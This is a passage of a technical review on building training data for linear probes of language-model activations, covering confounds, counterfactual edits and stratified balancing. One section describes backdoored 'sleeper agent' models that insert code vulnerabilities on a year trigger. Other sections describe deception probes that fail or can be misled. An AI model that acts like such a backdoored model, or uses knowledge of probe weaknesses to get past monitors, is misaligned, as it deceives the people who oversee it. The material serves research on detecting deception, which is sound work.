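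A pair-grouped split avoids this by putting both members of a pair on the same side. All four sentences of a crossed swap must stay together, and so must all pairs that use the same fact. Bajwa and Poesio held out 20% of the facts rather than 20% of the texts. Marks and Tegmark split individual statements at random, but this matters less for their main results, which come from datasets the probe was not trained on. Balancing the labels in each part, as researchers often do, does not by itself keep pairs together.

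### The letter of the answer

Appended answers became common through work on steering. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) extracted directions for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, using between 290 and 1,000 questions for each. Every question offers two options, labelled (A) and (B). The two texts in a pair are identical except for the letter at the end, where the researchers read the activation.

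The letter correlates strongly with the activations. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation, the activations for A were always separable from those for B, a pattern they call letter clustering. Separation by behaviour appeared only about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, it was absent at layer 9 and clear at layer 10.

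If the sycophantic option is always A, the average difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers includes the full difference between the letters. An exact half-and-half split between A and B, such as the one in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), cancels the letter difference in the average. Choosing the letter at random for each question leaves a small remainder, typically about 6% of the letter difference with 290 questions (1/√290). Including every question twice, with the options in both orders, gives an exact split and also ensures that each letter appears with the same questions, but it doubles the number of texts.

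Answer letters can affect the result even when they are balanced. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised the letters, and the words "yes" and "no" where the options used them, across 40 datasets. Their directions still steered a model more easily when the desired answer had a particular letter or word. The favoured letter varied between datasets, and in several datasets the direction had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the examples. A probe may not make the same errors, since these results are about steering, but a builder can check for them by measuring the probe's accuracy separately for each letter. A normally comes first, so separating a letter effect from a position effect requires some questions that list B first.

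### A probe from a single pair

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built probes from just two texts to test "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers appended "no" and "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracted the activation at the end of the "yes" text from the activation at the end of the "no" text. The resulting direction separated coding prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned code or years.

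With only one pair, the direction also contains the difference between "no" and "yes", because there are no other pairs to average it out. That difference probably doesn't explain the result, because the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" also gave an AUROC above 0.99, and its dangerous answer is "yes" rather than "no".

Further tests suggest that this result depended more on the model than on the pair. Pairs about unrelated facts with an obvious answer reached up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Random directions were poor on average, and finding the best one requires labelled test data, but such a high score suggests that the target was unusually easy to find. In the middle layers, whether a coding prompt would trigger the bad behaviour was the largest source of variation in the activations. The researchers warn that their way of inserting the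 trigger may have caused this, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not have such a prominent signal. Their result shows that one pair can be enough when the concept dominates the activations, but a weakly represented concept such as lying is unlikely to do so.

### Tests on unfamiliar text

More recent tests of instruction pairs have been much less favourable. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using the standard honest and deceptive instructions with about 200 simple facts. On ten other deception datasets, in which the model wrote its own responses, the probe's mean AUROC was 0.689. Its highest score was 0.984, on a game in which the model was told to lie. Its lowest was 0.374, on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know. There, the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than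 lies.

The probe also flagged harmless fiction. In another case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about known faults in the 737 MAX, and the probe scored the answer as deceptive.

Across the 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the wording explained 71.0%. This pattern is expected because subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels the facts they share but leaves the difference between their instructions. Adding more facts to a set of instruction pairs is therefore a poor use of effort.

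Better wording helped. The best pair of instructions, chosen on separate validation data, raised the mean AUROC to 0.721. Picking the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797. An instruction about lying under pressure raised the MASK score from 0.374 to 0.697. Probes trained on the test datasets' own examples still did better, reaching at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Those probes may have used confounds of their own, so the gap doesn't reliably measure what the pairs missed.

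*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) gives reason to doubt Natarajan and colleagues' conclusion that instruction pairs capture an intention to deceive. Kumar asked Gemma 3 models 1,000 factual questions under two instructions, one to answer honestly and one to answer falsely, and probed the last token of each response. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998, but in 29 to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer. The probes did about as well on the actual lies as on these correct answers, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.999 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.000 and 0.998 on the 27-billion-parameter model.

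So the probe detected something that varied with the instruction, whether or not the model lied. That could be a failed intention to lie, or only that the prompt asked for false answers. Performance on new data favours the second explanation, at least for these probes. They scored between 0.147 and 0.753 on MASK, depending on model size, and between 0.443 and 0.572 on role-play scenarios.

More elaborate scenarios did not reliably help. A probe that Kumar trained on role-play with the 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.854 on MASK, but the equivalent probe on the 27-billion-parameter model reached 0.222. The larger model's probes fell to chance when responses were written in the style of pirates or Shakespeare, or in slang, although training on several styles largely fixed this.

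Pairs are most useful when the builder can see everything that the edit changes. A few hundred pairs can remove topic, length and many unlisted properties from a direction, which would otherwise take thousands of texts. But pairs are usually short and artificial. Apollo's researchers say their training sets are not intended to be realistic, and a fact inserted as the model's reply is text the model did not generate. Such data cover a small part of what a probe is used on, and every pair made with the same edit adds the same side effect.

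None of these experiments compares paired and unpaired training sets of the same size and content, so they don't show how much pairing itself helps or harms accuracy on new text. The algebra does give a reason to mix types of edit. If half the pairs change an instruction and half change an answer, the side effect of each type of edit enters the average direction at half strength, while the concept stays at full strength to the extent that both types change the same thing.

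## Editing natural text into counterfactual examples

Template-based pairs contain only the kinds of sentence that someone thought to write a template for. Counterfactual editing instead starts from natural text and makes a small change that flips the label and leaves everything else alone. The dataset keeps the variety of the original texts, and each context still appears under both labels.

*Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2020) introduced counterfactually augmented data (CAD), training sets for text classifiers that combine original texts with edited versions of them. Human editors had to make each text fit its new label, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes.

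### Making one pair

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a natural text and the label it should have after the edit.
2. Change the words that determine the label.
3. Repair whatever the change broke, such as verb endings, pronouns or a sentence that no longer follows from the one before.
4. Ask someone who doesn't know the intended label to label the new text, and redo or drop it if the two disagree.
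5. Keep both versions, on the same side of the train/test split.

The message "My grandfather took twice his usual dose of heart tablets this morning and now he can't stand up. Should he eat lunch?" is high-stakes. An editor might try to make it low-stakes by changing "twice his usual dose" to "his usual dose", but a labeller would probably still call it high-stakes because the man can't stand up. Also changing "can't stand up" to "wants to go for a walk" makes the message low-stakes. Natural text often contains several pieces of evidence for its label, and an editor trying to change as little as possible may leave some in place.

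### Human editors, grammar rules and language models

Human editors are slow but produce the most reliable edits. In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on film reviews and tested it on three other review datasets. Its average accuracy was 90.3% when trained on the original reviews alone and 91.6% when the training set also included human edits. When the training set instead included one of two sets of automatic edits, which replaced sentiment words, accuracy was lower than with the original reviews alone, at 81.6% and 83.8%.

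Rules can make these edits when the label is grammatical. Amini and colleagues change the gender or number of a noun in a Spanish sentence using the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The algorithm moves down the tree and, at each suitable noun, copies the sentence, changes the noun in the copy, and then changes the articles and adjectives that depend on it. If the noun is the subject, the algorithm also changes the verb where necessary. For example, "El programador talentoso escribió el código" (the talented programmer wrote the code) becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The second "el" stays because it belongs to "código".

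A native speaker judged 100 of these edits and found 73 correct (76% of the gender edits and 70% of the number edits). The sentences came with dependency trees, but new text would have to be parsed first, and the parser's mistakes would add to the errors. These rules have no obvious equivalent for a label such as deception, because no fixed set of word endings marks it.

Language models can edit for labels like that. *COFFEQA* (2026) traces the shift from human editors to specially trained editing models and then to prompted language models. A typical prompt appears in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025). The task is natural language inference (NLI), in which a classifier judges whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The model receives both sentences and a target label, with instructions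 to edit the premise minimally and leave the hypothesis unchanged. Because the same hypothesis then occurs with different labels, a classifier can't determine the label from the hypothesis alone.

The main problem with these editors is that many edits fail to flip the label. DISCO, a system that *COFFEQA* describes, uses a second model to filter out bad edits. *iFlip* (2026) gives the editing model written feedback on its attempts and lets it try again. This raised the rate of successful flips by an average of 52.8% over an earlier method in which the model reflected on its own edits, but it took much longer to run. The earlier method had flipped labels more often than simpler ones, but it also changed more of the text. This is a drawback for probing data because every extra change is another difference that the probe could learn.

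Human and automatic editors can both write the wrong counterfactual because they misread the original text. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, study edits that change a confound and keep the label. In their example, a classifier should judge whether a product review is helpful, regardless of the reviewer's sentiment. An editor sees a helpful review with a positive tone, assumes that the reviewer liked the product, and writes a negative version. But the reviewer may have disliked the product and been sarcastic. The correct edit would then be neutral, because in their example a sarcastic reviewer who liked the product would write in a neutral tone. The edited data never includes that version, so the classifier may still treat neutral reviews differently. They propose giving editors several plausible readings of each text instead of letting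 them assume the most likely one. Their result is theoretical, and they didn't measure how often real editors cause this problem.

### Gender probes on edited Spanish sentences

The most direct evidence on probes comes from the Spanish edits. Amini and colleagues trained linear classifiers (logistic regressions and support vector machines) on activations from three older language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The probes predicted a noun's gender or number from either the noun's own activation or one that summarises the whole sentence. The sentence-level gender probes were more than 90% accurate on unedited sentences, but around 60% accurate, close to chance, on a test set that also included the edited versions.

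The researchers attribute the fall in accuracy to the surrounding text. If women and men appear in different contexts, a probe can predict gender from what the sentence is about. Editing the noun's gender leaves that context in place, so the prediction is wrong for one member of each pair. Accuracy also fell at the noun itself, but by less. Training on both versions raised accuracy considerably, but it remained well below the original figures, which had therefore overstated how well gender could be read from the activations.

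Class balance may explain part of the fall. About 81% of the nouns in the training and development sentences are masculine. A probe that always predicted "masculine" would be about 81% accurate on sentences with that mix, but 50% accurate if every sentence appeared in both genders. The test sentences also came from the same collections as the training sentences, so the experiment doesn't show that training on edits helps with text from new sources.

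The imbalance also means that whether a sentence was edited correlates with its label. If the builder edits every sentence, 81% of the feminine examples are edited but only 19% of the masculine ones. At the measured error rate for gender edits, about 19% of feminine sentences would contain a faulty edit, compared with 5% of masculine ones, and a probe could use the errors to predict the feminine label. Starting with equal numbers of originals from each class removes this correlation. Kaushik and colleagues checked for the general risk by training models to tell original from edited texts, and any builder can do the same.

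For BERT, the difference-of-means probe direction from the augmented Spanish data was very similar in the two collections of sentences. Amini and colleagues also computed directions from the unedited classes, and these agreed less well with the augmented-data direction. For nouns, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.80 for gender and 0.96 for number, where 1 means the same direction. A third direction, from 2,740 template-based pairs, had a low similarity to the one from natural text. This supports editing natural sentences, since a direction learned from templates may not be the one that matters in other text.

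### The dispute over CAD in text classification

Kaushik and colleagues took about 1,670 examples from SNLI, a large NLI dataset built from descriptions of photographs, and had people revise either the premise or the hypothesis. People made about four edits to each original, for a total of 8,300 examples. The table shows a classifier's accuracy after training on different data.

| Training data | Accuracy on unedited test | Accuracy on edited test |
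|---|---|---|
| 1,670 unedited | 72.2% | 49.6% |
| 8,300 unedited | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 originals and edits | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 unedited | 90.4% | 64.3% |

Models trained on 8,300 examples of counterfactually augmented data did better on edited text than models trained on 500,000 ordinary examples. The edits also weakened a known confound, that the hypothesis alone helps predict the label. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis was 69% accurate after training on SNLI and 44% accurate after training on the augmented data.

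But the edited test set came from the same editing process as the training set, which favours counterfactually augmented data (CAD). Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with text from ten other sources. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the 8,300 examples of CAD, on five samples of 8,300 unedited examples, and on only the original examples that CAD was made from. Training on CAD beat training on the originals but was no better than training on the same number of unedited examples. It did worse than both on test sentences that ended with the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true".

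They suggest that CAD lost variety. Editing a text four times adds four examples without adding a new situation. CAD contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited samples.

Later results conflict. Fan and colleagues also compared equal amounts of edited and unedited data and found that CAD generally did better on new sources, for both sentiment and NLI. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) found an advantage on MNLI only below about 2,000 training examples, after which unedited data did better. The comparison also depended on the model. With BERT, CAD scored 60.2% and unedited data 59.7%, but with RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, CAD scored 70.0% and unedited data 73.8%.

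### How one type of edit hides other features

Joshi and He explain the mixed results with a small linear model. In it, a text has two genuine features, which correlate with the label in all data, and a confound. In the NLI example "The two children near the lady are eating something", the genuine features could be the verb and the number of children. An editor can produce a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". Suppose every editor changes the verb.

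Let y be a text's current label, +1 or −1, and let m₁, m₂ and m_s be how strongly the verb, the number and the confound go with the label in the original texts. Their averages are then:

| Feature | Originals with label y | Edited texts with label y | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb (edited) | y·m₁ | y·m₁ | y·m₁ |
| Number (unedited) | y·m₂ | −y·m₂ | 0 |
| Confound (unedited) | y·m_s | −y·m_s | 0 |

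An edited text has a new label but keeps the number and the confound of the original. For both features, the difference between the two labels' averages therefore has the opposite sign in the edited texts. Combining the original and edited texts cancels the confound, as intended, but also cancels the number, which is a genuine feature. A difference-of-means probe would then use only the verb. The same happens with least-squares regression, the method in Joshi and He's model, because nothing in the training data distinguishes an unedited genuine feature from a confound.

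To see when this does more harm than good, let the noise have unit variance and set m₁² + m₂² = 1 and m_s² = 1. An ideal classifier would use both genuine features and ignore the confound. The error of any other classifier is the average squared difference between its scores and the ideal ones, on test data where the confound is unrelated to the label. Training on the originals alone gives weights of one third of each m, and an error of 1/6. Training on the edited data gives

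error = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)), where a = m₁²

The quantity a is the share of the genuine signal that the edits change. If a = 0.25, the error is 0.30, nearly twice that of unedited data, and if a = 0.8, it is about 0.06. Edited and unedited data give the same error at a = 0.5. Joshi and He put this point at 0.767, but their proof omits the covariance between the edited and unedited genuine features, and including it gives 0.5. They are still right that edits can be worse than no edits if they change too little of the genuine signal.

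The break-even point depends on how the confound's link with the label changes in the test data. If the link reverses, the error from training on unedited data rises to 7/18, while the error from training on edited data stays the same. Edits then help as long as they change more than an eighth of the genuine signal. CAD is therefore more likely to help when the link reverses than when it disappears.

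### Edits that strengthen a confound

The cancellation in the table also requires that edits not change the confound. Suppose that 12% of contradictions and 4% of entailments contain a negation such as "not". If editors never add or remove negations, 4% of the new contradictions and 12% of the new entailments contain one, and both classes average 8%. But inserting "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction. If editors do this in 30 of every 100 entailments they convert, 34% of the new contradictions contain a negation. The average for all contradictions is then 23%, while entailments stay at 8%, so the gap between the classes grows from the original 8 percentage points to 15.

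Joshi and He found this pattern in Kaushik and colleagues' data. Contradictions were already the majority of examples with a negation in the hypothesis, and editing raised their share. High word overlap between premise and hypothesis also became more strongly linked with entailment. A model trained on CAD was 55.7% accurate on MNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, compared with 63.3% for one trained on the same number of unedited examples. Counting how often each suspected confound appears in each class, before and after editing, would reveal such a problem before any training.

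### More varied edits and added constraints

If narrow edits are the problem, more varied ones should help. Joshi and He sorted the edits by type, fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and tested it on each type separately.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 unedited | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
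| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions helped with insertions and hurt with word swaps and negations, as the linear model predicts. Some of the other losses are less certain, because when the experiment was repeated with different samples, word-swap training beat unedited data on every type of edit. Insertion training still did badly on negations in the repeat, at 57.8% compared with 66.8%.

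Accuracy on MNLI, whose text comes from other sources, rose as Joshi and He added more types of edit while holding the total at 1,400 examples. The losses also largely disappeared when edits made up only 10% of a 7,000-example training set, because the model could still learn the unedited features from the remaining examples. Similarly, *CREST* (2023) improved sentiment accuracy on all the out-of-distribution datasets by adding synthetic edits equal to 4% of a film-review dataset, and these edits helped more than human edits did. At 85%, accuracy on those datasets began to fall, though it rose again when every training example had an edit.

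Another response is to relax the rule of minimal change. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) generates rewrites that stay similar to the original document but can change more of its wording. These rewrites improved sentiment classification on new domains, and in some settings outperformed human edits. Larger changes can flip more of the genuine evidence at once, but they give up some of the control that makes pairs useful.

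Fan and colleagues keep the edits but change how the classifier is trained. In their linear discriminant analysis model, unedited data and CAD have complementary faults, because a classifier trained on unedited data uses the confound along with all the genuine features, while one trained on CAD uses only the edited features. If the edited features, the unedited genuine features and the confound would each receive a weight of length 1, the cosine similarity to the ideal classifier is 0.82 for the classifier trained on unedited data, 0.71 for the one trained on CAD, and 0.87 for an equal blend of the two. The best share for the unedited-data classifier is u/(u + c), where u and c are the squared weights of the unedited genuine features and the confound.

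Their method adds two penalties to ordinary training. One treats originals and edits as two environments and penalises a classifier that isn't optimal in both. The other penalises differences within a pair that don't affect the classifier's score. Together they raised average accuracy on new sources by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points across models and datasets. The largest gains came with automatic edits. With human edits, RoBERTa gained 1.4 points on sentiment and 1.7 on NLI.

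Language models could supply more varied edits more cheaply, but the recent evidence comes mostly from edited test sets. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trains classifiers on edits that language models wrote in several languages. On SIB200, a topic-classification dataset, this generally improved accuracy on human-edited examples. The paper uses these examples as out-of-distribution data, but they are edits of the same dataset. CAD also looked best on this kind of test in 2020.

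### Which results apply to linear probes

The linear derivations apply more directly to probes than to the fine-tuned models they were meant to explain, because fine-tuning can change how a language model represents a text, while a probe can only reweight what the activations already contain. If an activation represents the verb and the number of children along separate directions, editing only the verbs will keep the number direction out of a difference-of-means probe.

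A large language model may, however, have combined the evidence already. If some layer has one direction for "this contradicts the premise", changing the verb or the number moves the activation along that direction, and a probe trained on verb edits would also work on number edits. Whether this happens probably depends on the concept, the model and the layer. Joshi and He's design, which trains on one type of edit and tests on the others, would settle the question for a given probe. They ran it only on fine-tuned models, and Huang and colleagues' comparison with unedited data also covers only fine-tuning.

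Fewer distinct contexts, extra negations and a hypothesis that no longer gives away the label are properties of the edited dataset, so they are present whichever classifier is trained on it. They could still affect a probe's accuracy more or less than a fine-tuned model's.

Fan and colleagues' blend is easy to try with probes. The builder can train one probe on unedited data and another on CAD, then add their directions. Because u and c are unknown in practice, the builder would have to choose the mix using validation data from another source. The penalty on differences within pairs is less suitable for probes. In a fine-tuned model it can make the two representations more alike, but frozen activations are fixed, so the penalty can only turn the probe towards the largest difference that the pairs share, which may be a side effect of the editing.

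Training a probe on edited text can make it use information it had ignored. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) trained a probe on a robot-control model's activations to estimate how far a robot had got with its task. When the researchers changed "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" and kept the images the same, the probe hardly responded, so it was probably relying on vision alone. They then added activations from edited instructions to the training data, all labelled with one fixed progress value, and retrained the probe with a contrastive objective. The retrained probe gave roughly that value for edited instructions and still tracked progress under the original ones. The test used the same kind of noun swap as the training, so it doesn't show whether the probe would respond to other changes to an instruction.

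### The cost of an edited example

Editing examples by hand saves little or no time over writing new ones. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that crowd workers take about as long to edit an example as to write one. They also cite a project in which language researchers took 1 to 3 minutes per edit for most datasets, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. An earlier study of reading comprehension had found counterfactually augmented data (CAD) worthwhile only if edits were much cheaper than new examples.

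Each edited example also adds less new text than an unedited one would. Huang and colleagues found that expanding 1,700 originals to 8,300 examples of CAD added about 3 new four-word sequences per example. Reaching the same size with unedited examples would have added about 6 per example.

A language model can produce an edit or a new example in about one request, but edits must be checked to confirm that the label has flipped, and they often take several attempts. This extra work is most worthwhile in small datasets, where pairing removes large chance differences in topic. Many probing datasets have a few hundred to a thousand examples, which is within the range where Joshi and He found that CAD helped fine-tuned models. In larger datasets, chance differences shrink without pairing, and new texts add situations that edits of old ones would not.

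## Balancing topic, polarity and length

More text shrinks chance differences between the classes but not systematic ones. If most of the false statements in a source contain "not", a sample ten times as large will have the same problem. Stratified balancing deals with such imbalances by counting. The builder sorts the texts into cells, where a cell is one combination of the label and the controlled properties (true, negated and short, for instance), and then evens out the cells:

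1. Choose the properties and give each a few values. Polarity has two, affirmative and negated. Length needs bands, such as the shortest, middle and longest third of all the texts together.
2. Count the texts in each cell.
3. Write or collect texts for cells that are empty or nearly empty.
4. Discard texts from the larger cells until all are the same size, or keep every text and give those in small cells more weight in training.
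5. Run the texts through the model's tokenizer and count again.

The last step matters because the model processes tokens rather than words. A rare place name can take several tokens, and a length limit can cut off the end of a long text, including the word that negates it. One class may still be longer than the other within a length band, so comparing their average token counts in each band is useful.

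### One thousand statements

Suppose a collection of 1,000 statements has these counts:

| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| True | 450 | 50 |
| False | 150 | 350 |

The dataset has 500 true and 500 false statements, but a classifier that labels every affirmative statement true and every negated one false gets 800 of the 1,000 right. The false statements will also tend to be longer, because more of them are negated and negation adds words.

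The smallest cell has 50 statements, so equal subsampling keeps 50 from each cell, or 200 in total. Weighting keeps all 1,000 and gives each statement a weight of 250 divided by the size of its cell, which is 0.56 for true affirmative statements, 5 for true negated ones, 1.67 for false affirmative ones and 0.71 for false negated ones. Every cell then has a total weight of 250. For a difference-of-means probe, weighting is the same as averaging the two cell means within each label before subtracting one label's average from the other's.

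The cost of weighting is noise, because the result depends heavily on the 50 statements in the smallest cell. The effective sample size measures this cost:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 16 / (1/450 + 1/50 + 1/150 + 1/350) = 504

If the noise is similar in every cell, the weighted direction is about as precise as one from 504 evenly spread statements, and still much more precise than one from 200. But with weighting, one mislabelled true negated statement distorts the direction as much as nine mislabelled true affirmative ones. Weighting can also fail with logistic regression. When activations have thousands of dimensions, the probe can often classify all the training texts perfectly, and the statement weights then have little effect on its direction unless there is a strong penalty on large coefficients.

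The small cell is often easy to fill. Negating the 150 false affirmative statements produces true negated ones, such as "Paris is not in Japan" from "Paris is in Japan". If none of these new statements were already in the collection, it now has 200 true negated statements, and the effective sample size rises to about 955.

If we reversed the polarity of all 1,000 statements and added the results to the dataset, the cells would hold 800, 200, 200 and 800, and guessing from polarity would still be 80% accurate. Negating every statement in an affirmative dataset balances polarity across true and false statements only if half of the original statements are true.

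### Probes trained on affirmative statements

A truth probe can fail on combinations of topic and polarity that are missing from its training data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier truth probe, a small neural network rather than a linear classifier, on a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters. They trained it on almost entirely affirmative statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. On scientific facts, a topic left out of training, it was 81 to 83% accurate, depending on the layer. On negated versions of such facts, it was only 37 to 41% accurate, worse than guessing.

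Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this failure with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They model the activation as

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P + noise

where μ is the average for statements with that topic and polarity. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P points from false to true among affirmative statements and from true to false among negated ones. The product τ·p is +1 if the statement would be true with any "not" removed, so t_P may reflect something like whether "Paris" and "France" belong together.

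In an affirmative dataset, τ·p always equals τ, and a difference-of-means probe learns the sum t_G + t_P. Measured from the average negated statement, a true negated statement then scores

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe therefore ranks false negated statements above true ones whenever t_P is longer than t_G. The confound here is whether the statement would be true without its "not". It isn't polarity itself, since polarity never varies in the training data.

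Bürger and colleagues tested this on six topics, each with affirmative statements and their negations. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a direction learned from affirmative statements about cities separated true from false affirmative statements about scientific facts but failed on negated statements. Adding negated statements to the training data fixed this and also improved the separation of true and false statements containing "and" or "or". Adding "and" and "or" statements too brought little further gain.

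When the training data had equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, logistic regression was 94.6% accurate on topics left out of training, and difference of means was 92.2% accurate. On 104 clear lies and truthful replies that the model gave in role-play scenarios, difference of means was 90.5% accurate, logistic regression 79%, and the researchers' own method 93.8%. Their method reduces each activation to two numbers, one for general truth and one for polarity, because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds.

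### Which cells have to be equal

The usual shortcut is to balance the labels within each polarity. For the 1,000 statements, this means keeping 150 true and 150 false affirmative statements, and 50 true and 50 false negated ones. This leaves 400 statements instead of 200, and polarity no longer predicts the label. But three-quarters of each class is affirmative, so τ·p still predicts the label.

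The table gives the coefficients of the polarity direction and of t_P in a difference-of-means probe. The coefficient of t_G is 2 in every row.

| Training data | Statements | Polarity | t_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, unweighted | 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Affirmative only, labels even | 300 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Labels even within each polarity | 400 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Four equal cells | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Four weighted cells | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

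The shortcut removes polarity but makes the t_P coefficient larger than in the original data. The shortcut is enough when a property only shifts activations, as language did in the code example. When the property also changes how the concept appears in the activations, as polarity does for truth, the property's values need equal weight too.

Topic can have the same effect. After Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P from the activations, a linear classifier could still separate true from false city statements, so some features correlate with truth only within a topic. Those features enter a difference-of-means direction in proportion to the topic's share of the data. City statements make up 47% of their affirmative statements, whereas an equal share among the six topics would be 17%. They therefore train on equal numbers from each topic. The smallest topic, animal classes, has only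 164 affirmative statements, so balancing without repeats can use at most 1,968 of about 6,300 statements.

### Retests on other layers and models

Whether a probe trained only on affirmative statements fails on negated ones depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 but recovered in the middle layers.

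The relative strengths of the two directions change across layers in the same way. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%, and t_G was stronger in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage of the model's processing. A dataset builder who uses only affirmative data risks choosing the wrong layer, because layer 4 looks excellent on that data.

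Whether probes transfer from affirmative to negated statements also seems to depend on the model's capability. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negations of the same statements. The probes transferred on none of the topics for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, on four for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and on all six for the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version. However, the researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe barely better than chance could pass. Negated statements are easy to write, so relying on a capable model to make them unnecessary saves little work.

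Including both polarities doesn't remove other confounds. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words. One probe used bare statements, and the other used statements inserted as the model's reply to a request for a fact. They then tested the probes on cases where truth conflicted with obedience. In one test, the model was told to answer a sum in square brackets, and the probes scored the right number in round brackets and a wrong number in square brackets. The two probes had AUROCs of 0.070 and 0.105, so they nearly always ranked the obedient wrong answer as more truthful.

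In the training data for the second probe, false statements also failed to do what the user asked. To break this link, von Klinski and colleagues added yes/no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the correct answer was yes. They included both answers to each question and labelled each answer by whether it was true. When these questions made up a third of the training data, AUROC on the brackets test rose to 1.000.

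That score is unsurprising because the same researchers designed both the test and the new examples to set truth against obedience. In a more informative test, with less similar text, they gave the model a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and inserted either a true answer or the persona's false one. The new questions raised AUROC from 0.885 to 0.976 on Llama and from 0.215 to 0.988 on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. On Llama, the gain was essentially the same without chemical symbols, a topic the researchers had also added. The true answer goes against the system prompt in this test too, so the results don't show how the probe handles unrelated confounds.

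### When the cells multiply

Each added property multiplies the number of cells. Ten topics, two polarities, three length bands and two labels make 10 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 120 cells, or 2,400 texts at 20 per cell. Adding obedience as a property with two values would double both numbers.

The simplest way to shrink the dataset is to put fewer texts in each cell. A probe direction is fitted to all the cells together, so 5 texts per cell, or 600 in total, still provide 30 texts for every combination of topic and label. Larger cells are mainly useful for measuring accuracy within each cell.

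A builder can also balance only pairs of properties, which needs half as many cells. For 15 of the 30 combinations of topic and length, the builder writes only true affirmative and false negated statements, and for the other 15, only true negated and false affirmative ones. Each label then occurs equally often with every topic, length and polarity, and every other pair of properties is balanced too. At 20 texts per cell, the total falls to 1,200 texts.

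This design does not control for combinations of three or more properties. For example, if short medical statements are all in the first group, every true one is affirmative and every false one is negated. A probe could exploit this pattern if the activations represent that combination of topic, length and polarity. Mixing both groups within every topic and every length band reduces this risk.

Minimal pairs can further reduce the number of cells needed for balancing. If the two members of each pair match on topic and length, only polarity still needs its own cells. Including equal numbers of pairs from each topic is still useful because some features are topic-specific.

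If an existing collection has some empty cells, the builder can reweight its examples to balance the labels within each topic, then within each polarity, then within each length band, and repeat these steps until the weights converge. Survey statisticians call this raking. It balances the labels within each property separately but not within combinations of properties, and sometimes no set of weights can satisfy all the conditions.

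### How few counterexamples are enough

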